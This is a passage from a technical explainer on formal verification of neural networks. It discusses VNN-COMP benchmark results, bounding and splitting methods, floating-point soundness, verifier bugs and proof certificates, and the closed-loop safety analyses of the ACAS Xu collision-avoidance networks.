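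However, the benchmarks differ in many other ways. The lattice networks have a special structure that allows fast verification, and many of their weights are zero, so their effective size is smaller than their parameter count. Transformers use operations that are harder to bound tightly than ReLU. The cGAN benchmark replaces pixels with a few numbers that generate them, and each of those numbers varies only within a small range.

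### Why the solved shares can mislead

The benchmarks' proposers also chose how difficult they would be. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, the proposers removed instances that a quick bound could prove. For one new benchmark of image classifiers, the proposers drew 30% of the instances from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

MetaRoom tests image classifiers with 5,376 inputs against camera movements, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. This success rate and the 62% rate on transformers depend on the size of the changes tested as well as the number of inputs.

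An instance counts as "solved" if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of traffic sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of 45 instances, but all 36 were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

The totals also don't show how fast the field is improving, because the benchmarks change each year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 regular benchmarks, compared with 24 a year later. Progress is clearer on ACAS Xu, where verification originally took from seconds to days and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each.

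A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, in about a second each where times are listed, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This is weak evidence that transformers of this size are easy to verify. The benchmark's proposers had removed instances with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's answers counted as correct because no other tool produced a counterexample, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

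### The nearest thing to a controlled test

Isolating the effect of input dimension requires keeping the network fixed and changing only the number of inputs that vary. The VGG16 benchmark comes closest to this. All 18 instances use the same network, and the properties range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. The listed dimension of 150,528 is therefore the maximum, and some instances have a far smaller effective input dimension.

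α,β-CROWN proved the first 15 instances in 9 to 26 seconds each. The last three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, at least 40 times as long. Vibecheck proved one of those three, and the other two tools that managed the first 15 proved none of them. A network with 138 million parameters is evidently no obstacle when the problem is easy enough.

The benchmark is consistent with a strong effect of dimension, but it doesn't show how verification time grows with each added pixel. The jump probably occurs because the last three instances vary many more pixels, but Ladner and colleagues don't list the number for each instance, so readers can't plot time against dimension. The images also differ between instances, and 18 is a small sample.

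### Estimating the cost of a particular proof

The width of the region also matters, as SuperSimple's results show. This deliberately basic tool searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, without splitting the problem. It solved 1,551 regular instances (46%).

A single pass of bound propagation can do better on hundreds or thousands of inputs that vary slightly than on five that vary widely. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, it found only 54 of the 139 proofs that the best tools found. On a benchmark of image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs, it found 21 proofs, compared with 25 for the winning tool. Many of the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of inputs, which makes the bounds loose, while each image property covers only small changes to one picture.

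The two cases differ when that first pass fails. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller boxes, which a verifier can easily check, and the best tools went on to prove all 139 ACAS Xu properties. Halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs would produce more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes. For images, tools usually split instead on whether individual ReLUs are on or off. This can work well, and α,β-CROWN proved 127 CIFAR-100 instances after the proposers removed those that a quick bound could prove. But the number of cases then depends on how many ReLUs are unstable.

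A sensible trial therefore starts with a cheap pass like SuperSimple's on a sample of the properties. The engineer can count the properties left unsettled and the unstable ReLUs in each, then run a complete verifier on them with a short time limit. If most finish quickly, the whole job may be feasible, but a few slow instances can still take up most of the total time. When the RWTH Aachen researcher Konstantin Kaulen tested six image classifiers on 60,000 properties, only 5% reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. Those 2,994 runs alone would take about 35 days on one machine.

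If the trial goes badly, the engineer can sometimes change the problem. Fixing some of the inputs or narrowing their ranges makes the proof easier but weakens the claim. A network with fewer ReLUs or layers has fewer possible regions.

Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. Two of Kaulen's six classifiers had the same wide design and the same 3,072 inputs. Verification timed out on 14.3% of properties for the one trained and tested with pixel changes of up to 2/255, but on only 1.3% for the one trained and tested with changes four times as large. The second network also classified fewer images correctly, 58% against 85%, so a network that is easier to verify may be less accurate.

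## Proving a property over a whole low-dimensional domain

Running a network on a grid of inputs proves nothing about the inputs between the grid points, unless we can bound how fast the output changes. One remedy is to round every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network, so that the network only receives inputs that have been checked. Other methods leave the network as it is and bound its output over whole regions, splitting a region when the bound is too loose.

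### Checking every input after rounding

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) place a rounding step q before a network f, so the deployed program computes f(q(x)). Because q has only finitely many possible outputs, running f on each of them covers every input the program can receive.

Jia and Rinard tested this on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Such a network replaces a large lookup table of scores for the possible advisories. The table provides a natural grid of 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. The training data for the original ACAS Xu networks is not public, so they trained two of their own, a small one with five hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and a large one with seven layers of 100.

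Running the small network on every grid point took 0.384 seconds on a single processor core, and the large one took 0.866 seconds. One run can settle any number of properties, because each only requires another pass over the same outputs. ReluVal, a verifier that bounds the output over boxes, took 0.622 seconds for one property of the small network and 171 seconds for the same property of the large one.

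That property has only 60 grid points within its limits, and Jia and Rinard checked them in 0.002 seconds. Those points are not quite enough for a complete check, which must include every grid point to which some covered input rounds, as the paper's formal definition requires. The property covers angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and an angle of −0.4 rounds to about −0.47, which lies outside the limits.

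Rounding reduces accuracy. The grid's 41 angles around a full circle are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. At the grid points, which rounding doesn't change, the small network gave the same advisory as the lookup table 96.87% of the time and the large one 98.54%. Jia and Rinard did not measure accuracy between grid points. They relied on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advisories. An engineer would have to run such a test before using rounding in a different application.

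The number of inputs is the other limit. At the large network's speed, adding a sixth input with 41 values would raise the time from under a second to about 36 seconds, and adding five such inputs instead of one would raise it to about three years. A finer grid also takes longer to check, since halving the spacing of all five inputs produces about 32 times as many points.

When a network has few inputs and the application tolerates rounding them to a coarse grid, enumeration is the method to try first. It only requires running the network, so the architecture hardly matters. The proof covers the program with its rounding step, so if someone later removes that step, the network may violate the property between grid points.

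### Bounding the output over a box

Bound propagation works on the original network. It starts with a range for each input, works out a range for each ReLU in the first layer, uses those to get ranges for the next layer, and so on to the output. A network with one input is enough to show how this works and why it can fail. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − b.

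The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. It is true because y is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x.

Interval arithmetic alone does not prove the property. It gives 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and, since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, it gives 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. No input reaches the upper bound, because it requires both a = 1, which needs x = 1, and b = 0, which needs x ≤ 0.5.

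Better methods keep track of how a and b depend on x. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the straight line

u(z − l) / (u − l)

never falls below ReLU(z). Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, combine this upper limit with the lower limits 0 and z. For a, the line gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For b, any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit. Together they give

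y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, and with α = 1 it can reach 1.5. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 0.75. The α in α,β-CROWN, the 2026 competition winner, refers to such slopes, which the tool adjusts automatically to tighten its bounds. In this example no slope gives a bound below 0.75, so the verifier has to split the problem.

### Splitting the inputs

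We split the range of x at 0.5. On the left, x − 0.5 is never positive, so b = 0, and a is at most 0.5. Therefore y ≤ 0.5. On the right, both ReLUs are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So y ≤ 0.6 on both halves, which proves the property.

The right half shows why keeping the formulas matters. Plain intervals give 0.5 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5 there, which proves only y ≤ 1, so a tool that used nothing else would have to keep splitting the domain. On a piece of width w to the right of 0.5, plain intervals give y ≤ 0.5 + w, so five pieces of width 0.1 are enough to prove y ≤ 0.6. No number of pieces would prove y ≤ 0.5, although that is also true. Input splitting therefore works best when the property holds by some margin.

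Rubies-Royo and colleagues set out the general procedure as a recursion:

1. Compute bounds for the box. If they prove the property, discard the box.
2. If the bounds fail but every ReLU is always on or always off in the box, they are exact, so the box contains a real counterexample.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and apply the procedure to each half.

With several inputs, the tool must also choose which input's range to cut. ReluVal estimates how strongly each input can affect the output, multiplies that by the width of the input's range, and cuts the range of the input with the largest product. But the estimate can be very loose, or come from a tiny corner of the box. Rubies-Royo and colleagues instead calculate how much the bounds at the undecided ReLUs would change if one side of the box moved slightly, which economists call a shadow price. They report that this method produces considerably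 fewer pieces on the ACAS Xu networks.

### Splitting the ReLUs

A verifier can also split on whether a ReLU is on or off. In the example, suppose it starts with a. If a is off, then x ≤ 0, so b is off too and y = 0. If a is on, then y = x − b. Since b is at least x − 0.5, y is at most 0.5. These two cases prove the property, so the verifier doesn't have to split on b.

A network has finitely many ReLUs, so this kind of splitting must end, leaving only linear problems to solve. The method is therefore complete in principle, even for true properties that hold with zero margin, such as y ≤ 0.5 when the maximum of y is exactly 0.5.

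The main practical problem is avoiding most of the cases. Reluplex, the 2017 solver, treats a network as a set of linear constraints plus a condition for each ReLU, and it splits on a ReLU only when it cannot satisfy that condition otherwise. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) passes the whole input set through the network one ReLU at a time. If the ReLU's input is positive throughout the set, the set stays the same. If the input is negative throughout, that coordinate becomes zero. The set splits in two only if both signs occur.

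Bak and colleagues' tool finished about 120 of 180 ACAS Xu instances within ten minutes each when it followed one path to the output before starting another, and about 90 when it went through the network layer by layer. Following one path at a time helped mainly with false properties, where a single path can lead straight to a counterexample. After further improvements, the tool verified all 180 instances in under ten minutes each on a laptop.

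The choice of ReLU matters as well. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. They ask whether f can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier starts with ReLU(2x₁) and assumes it is off, then x₁ ≤ 0, so the other ReLU is also off, f is 0, and that whole branch is finished. If it starts by assuming that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is off, it learns only that x₁ ≤ x₂, which leaves the state of ReLU(2x₁) open.

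One experiment used the same solver, Marabou, throughout and changed only its rule for choosing which ReLU to split on after the first three levels of splits. On 170 ACAS Xu queries with a one-hour limit, the weakest rule left 63 unfinished, while a rule learned from earlier queries left 23. The learned rule took about two hours to train, so it is mainly useful for someone with many queries about the same network. It finished only two more queries than the best fixed rule.

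α,β-CROWN combines ReLU splitting with bound propagation. When it assumes that a ReLU is on or off, it includes that assumption in the bound calculation, which is the part that the β in its name refers to. Graphics processors can carry out this calculation for many cases at once.

Whether to split inputs or ReLUs depends largely on how much each split tightens the bounds. Suppose a ReLU reads the sum of d inputs whose ranges have the same width. Halving the range of one input narrows the range of the sum by a fraction 1/(2d). With five inputs that is 10%, and the same split narrows the range of every other ReLU that depends on that input, so a few splits can determine whether many ReLUs are on or off. With 3,072 inputs it is about 0.016%, which is too little to determine the state of almost any ReLU. Splitting a ReLU into its on and off cases removes all the looseness at that ReLU, however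 many inputs it has, and each case restricts all the inputs together.

PyRAT, the tool that came third in 2026, can split inputs on smaller networks and problems, and it splits ReLUs on larger networks, according to Ladner and colleagues. If a network has few inputs but wide, deep layers, an engineer can try both methods on a sample of properties, since neither is always better.

### When the arithmetic differs

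Proofs by bounding and splitting usually assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, so the result can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic with rounding downwards. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gives 1. The result can also depend on precision, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

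Hardware that adds numbers in parallel can vary the order between runs, so one network can return slightly different outputs for the same input. Even a verifier that handles its own rounding errors perfectly proves a property of the real-number function, and that property may not hold for the running program. Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks they had designed to expose this gap, and all of them failed to bound the output of the deployed program. The result shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen in networks that weren't designed to cause them.

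Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the usual 32-bit implementation sometimes decreases. A network whose output has been proved to rise with one of its inputs may therefore show small dips when it runs. Tools that verify program code can model the rounded operations directly, but they do not scale well to large networks.

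Proving a stricter limit than the one required is often a practical way to allow for rounding error. If an engineer can bound the total rounding error on the deployed hardware, tightening the limit by that amount is enough. In the worked example, y never exceeds 0.5 in exact arithmetic, so rounding would have to add more than 0.1 to break the limit of 0.6. Enumeration avoids the problem if the engineer runs it on the deployed program and the program always returns the same output for the same input. Jia and Rinard ran their enumeration on a workstation, so a manufacturer would have to repeat it on the flight computer or on an exact simulation of it.

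Small numerical differences also affect counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool might prove the property inside the limits while another found a violation just outside them. The 2026 rules dropped the tolerance on inputs. They kept a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on outputs, but only for awarding points, so a counterexample that relied on it could not overturn another tool's proof.

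### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complex programs, and they contain bugs. The organisers recorded the following incorrect results on the regular track in 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
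| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had no incorrect results. These figures include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. The figures are consistent with that, since Agate had 661 incorrect results on the sentence classifiers, where the best tools found 662 valid counterexamples. For most of the other tools, the published totals don't show which kind of mistake occurred.

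A tool can also avoid penalties without proving anything. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and it reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox reported that 115 properties hold. The organisers penalised none of these answers, and they may all be right.

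The competition can expose a false proof only if somebody produces a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026, ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark.

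SoundnessBench, which the same paper introduces, addresses this by hiding counterexamples in the networks. Its developers train the network to misclassify a chosen input near a training example and to classify the surrounding inputs correctly. They then discard every case in which a strong search still finds the counterexample. They plant no counterexample for half of the original examples, so that a tool's developers cannot assume that every property is false. The original collection contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and Zhou and colleagues used it to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

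The 2025 competition included a version of the benchmark in which every instance had a counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, any reported proof probably indicated a bug. In the 2026 version, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, gave one. Passing such a test makes a tool more credible, but the test would not detect a bug that affects only other kinds of network.

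### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its reasoning as a certificate for a separate, much simpler program to check. In the worked example, a counterexample would need y > 0.6. When a is on and b is off, y = x and x ≤ 0.5. Adding 0.6 < x and x ≤ 0.5 gives 0.6 + x < x + 0.5, or 0.1 < 0, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), meaning that each inequality is taken once and the two are added. The checking program only has to add and compare.

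Larger cases have more inequalities and fractional multipliers, but the check is the same. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes the multipliers as exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the check, and proves that in d dimensions at most d + 1 of them need to be nonzero. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows linearly with the size of the inequalities and the fractions. The solver that finds the multipliers does not need to be reliable, because a wrong certificate fails the check.

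A full proof needs such a certificate for every case and a record that the cases cover the whole domain, so proof files can become extremely large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove facts that the solver derived but never needed. Their best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but adds 7% to 20% to verification time.

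Few users can demand a certificate yet. In 2025, tools could not produce one when the verifier had first simplified the network, a common way to handle larger networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that the simplified network has the property, and the other shows that its possible outputs include all those of the original. Even projects that use an interactive theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, may accept the verifier's answer without proof, as *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) acknowledges about its own system. The VNN-COMP organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

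### What to ask for when someone claims a proof

The claim should state the domain as limits on each input, in the units the sensor measures, and describe any rescaling or rounding applied before the network. It should also state the property in machine-readable form. But the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar.

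The third item is the exact network file. A proof depends on every weight, so retraining the network, even briefly, or compressing its weights to fit a smaller chip means proving the property again.

The claim should state which arithmetic the proof covers. If it covers only real numbers, the supplier should explain how much rounding error the deployed program can add and whether the property still holds with that error. The hardware used for verification can also matter. PyRAT can use a GPU, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

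Finally, the supplier should provide a certificate and the program that checks it. If the verification tool can't produce a certificate, the supplier should instead give the tool's name, version and settings, since some tools offer several kinds of analysis. NNV, for example, can run an exact analysis, but a faster mode for large networks gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A second, independently built verifier can then try to reproduce the result from the same files.

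## What has been proved about aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks are the standard example of verifiable neural networks, and current tools can answer every question in the usual benchmark. However, each of those questions concerns a single piece of advice. Researchers have also studied whether the advice keeps two aircraft apart. They proved that it does in some encounters and found collisions in others.

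### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu gives an aircraft one of five advisories when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means do nothing, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The designers used a mathematical model of how encounters develop to calculate a score for each advisory in each situation, where the lowest score indicates the best advisory, and stored the scores in a table.

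The table is large because it takes seven quantities to describe a situation. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) gives its size as 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. The designers removed values in regions where the scores barely change, but about two gigabytes remained, which may be too much for the certified computers on an unmanned aircraft.

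Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the remaining five quantities (a distance, two angles and two speeds) as input and returns five scores.

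Each network has 13,305 weights and constants. All 45 together have about 600,000, a thousandth as many numbers as the table, and fit into about three megabytes. They only approximate the table, so someone has to check that their advice still makes sense.

### What the ten properties cover

The distance input runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles. The two angles can take any value. The aircraft's own speed runs from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200. In 2017, the team behind the Reluplex solver published ten properties over parts of this box. Three of them show how much the properties vary:

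| Property | Situation | Requirement | Share of the box | Reluplex result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 feet away and slow (60 ft/s or less), own aircraft fast (1,145 ft/s or more) | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | Proofs for 41 networks in 110 hours; 4 networks unfinished |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, both fast | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | 1 in 40 million | Proofs for all 42 networks tested, in 8 hours |
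| 7 | Any values of the five inputs, with a large vertical separation | The network never advises a strong turn | All of it | Unfinished on the one network tested |

To get the share of the box, we multiply the shares of the five ranges. For property 3, this gives

(300/60,760) × (0.12/6.283) × (0.0416/6.283) × (220/1,100) × (240/1,200) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

VNN-COMP uses the same ten properties. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Property 2 covers the same region as property 1, and property 4 covers a region with no volume because it fixes the intruder's relative heading at zero. For the 40 networks checked only on properties 1 to 4, the benchmark therefore covers about 0.02% of the box.

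The proportion of the input box's volume that the proofs cover doesn't measure how much of the risk they cover, since most of the box contains distant intruders that pose no danger. Still, someone who hears that tools have "verified ACAS Xu" could easily think the proofs cover much more than they do.

### From days to two minutes

Property 6 requires a network to output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Reluplex took about 50 hours to prove it on one network and 28 hours to prove property 9, also on one network. In 2026, three tools met the 116-second limit on every instance, making them at least 1,500 times faster than Reluplex on property 6.

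Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, and the tools may also have become unusually good at this test. Bak and colleagues chose these networks in 2020 because many other researchers had already used them, which made results easier to compare. Developers have had years to tune their programs on the same 45 networks, so a new five-input network may take longer to verify.

In 2026, 47 of the 186 instances, about a quarter, were "violated", meaning they had counterexamples. What a violation means depends on the property. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks it tested, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the property was stricter than the system needed. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may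 continue to favour turning even when the intruder is far away.

Checking property 8 exposed a real fault in the network. The property requires that, if the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large, the network either repeats that advisory or gives "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

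Some useful properties compare two runs. Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers an output (or never raises it), so proving it requires comparing the same network's outputs on two inputs. Proving that a retrained network is equivalent to the old one requires comparing two networks on the same input. The first version of the competition's specification language could not express either comparison directly. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0 supports several networks in one specification.

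### Why correct advice can still end in a collision

Property 3 requires the network to advise a turn when two aircraft approach each other head-on. At the lowest speeds it covers, 980 and 960 feet per second, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft less than 30 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so no advisory can prevent one if these two are at the same altitude.

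The property is still worth checking, because a network that advised "clear of conflict" at that moment would have a serious fault. But proving it gives no reason to expect that the aircraft will stay apart. With a more distant intruder, a network could satisfy a rule that demands a turn by alternating between left and right advisories every second, and the aircraft would continue almost straight ahead.

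Properties like these concern the network's output at one moment, so checking them is open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification covers the whole cycle, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the new positions become the network's next input. In ACAS Xu, the advisory also determines which of the 45 networks gives the next advisory.

### Following encounters forwards

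A tool can verify the closed loop by following a set of starting states forwards in time. At each step, it works out every advisory the network could give for states in the set, then moves the set forward one step under each one. If two advisories are always possible, the number of sets doubles at every step and reaches 512 by the tenth. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues calculate that a tool that doesn't record which advisory produced which set could end up with 781,250 instead. Tools also tend to replace each exact set with a simpler one that contains it, and the excess can build up over a long encounter.

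Julian and Kochenderfer used a forward method to prove the safety of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system inspired by early ACAS Xu prototypes. Bak and Tran (2022) report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the calculation covered 74 million pieces of the state space and took 227 processor-hours. The networks had half as many neurons per layer as those of ACAS Xu, and the aircraft with the system flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder at a fixed 185. With these simplifications, the method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a delay before the pilot responds.

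Manzanas Lopez and colleagues worked with the ACAS Xu networks themselves. They designed ten encounters in which the aircraft would collide if neither turned. In one, the two fly head-on at 600 feet per second each, starting 120,000 feet apart. Both aircraft stay at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are used, and the intruder flies straight. Using two tools, NNV and nnenum, they proved that the aircraft stay apart in all ten encounters. NNV took an average of 39 hours per encounter, and nnenum took less than three minutes.

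These proofs cover a small part of the situations that could arise. Within each encounter, the aircraft's starting position can vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other, but the speeds and headings are fixed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend the ten encounters to cover the whole state space.

The two tools also disagreed about some advisories in two of the encounters. In simulations of one encounter, a chase from behind, the aircraft positions they calculated differed by an average of 243 feet in one direction. The tools calculate the aircraft's motion differently, which may explain this. Near a boundary between two advisories, a tiny numerical difference can change the advisory and therefore the aircraft's path. Both paths were safe here, but the example shows that a closed-loop proof depends on the details of the motion model as well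 as on the network.

### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran started from the collisions and asked which earlier states could have led to them. Their method has five steps:

1. Round the positions, speeds and heading before they reach the network, much as Jia and Rinard rounded its inputs.
2. Divide all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other into small pieces. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 pieces.
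3. Take one piece and run the motion backwards by one second. For a fixed turn rate this is a linear calculation, so the tool can transform the whole set at once without approximating.
4. Run the networks on every rounded state in the earlier set. Keep only the states where a network would really have given the advisory that leads to the piece.
5. Repeat the backward step until no states remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

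If no states remain for any piece, the system with rounding never lets the aircraft collide. If the search gets beyond the system's range, it has found a path from a normal starting position to a collision.

Working backwards saves effort because the tool never examines encounters that end safely. Using the two speeds from the HorizontalCAS analysis, Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in 61 seconds. It ran on a server with 128 virtual processors, so the saving over 227 processor-hours is smaller than the running time suggests, but still large.

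They then allowed every speed in the system's operating range. The search found collisions, usually in less than a minute. Since the rounding could have caused them, Bak and Tran replayed the same starting states on the original networks without rounding. The aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

In one of these encounters, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft moves too slowly to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder is coming from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from its path. The system advises a turn that steers the aircraft back in front of the intruder.

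A third collision, with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second, may result from how the network represents angles. An intruder directly behind the aircraft is at an angle of either −π or π, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the input range. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so the input jumped from one end of the range to the other, and the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. An engineer could not learn of the problem from a list of limits for each input, because the list does not record that the two ends meet.

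### How much the collisions matter

Bak and Tran's model uses assumptions that favor the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. The model also checks for collisions only once a second. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, because a real intruder can turn and a real pilot can hesitate, but they make the counterexamples harder to dismiss, because noisy sensors or slow responses can't have caused the collisions.

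The collisions are rare, however. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained an average of 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitudes, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. The simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole range, so these rates don't show how often such encounters would happen in real traffic.

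The simulations also made high speeds look safer than they are. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, no aircraft flying faster than about 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

The system can reasonably be defended despite these failures, because designers usually judge collision avoidance by how much it reduces near collisions, and a system can prevent many while failing in a few encounters. No system could avoid every fast intruder that deliberately chased an aircraft. This defence is weaker for the chase from behind, where the advice caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The counterexamples do not show whether compression caused the faults, because the original table might give the same advice.

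Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounding never allows a collision in their model if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the result is of little use for most unmanned aircraft. In the range from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision with the original networks, at 964.

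Because the networks have few inputs, Bak and Tran could search the whole operating range, which is how they found the faults. A low input dimension makes a verifier more likely to reach an answer, but whether that answer is "safe" depends on the system.

### Closed-loop tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests closed-loop tools on a broader range of systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, including a cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. No network has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The organisers reused the benchmarks from 2025, and the tools' verdicts were essentially unchanged, although one tool became much faster.

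The benchmarks include VerticalCAS, their closest system to ACAS Xu, but not ACAS Xu itself. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend, using nine networks with three inputs and 100 ReLUs each. In the test, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder, descending at one of four rates. The property requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for the next ten seconds.

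The pilot can respond to most advisories with several different accelerations. The specification requires a proof that covers every choice, but the three tools that attempted the benchmark each used a fixed rule to choose one. When the pilot always applied the middle acceleration, all three proved the property for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. CORA and CROWN-Reach also analyzed the case of a pilot who always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder, and could then prove the property only at 19.5. Each result took less than half a second to compute.

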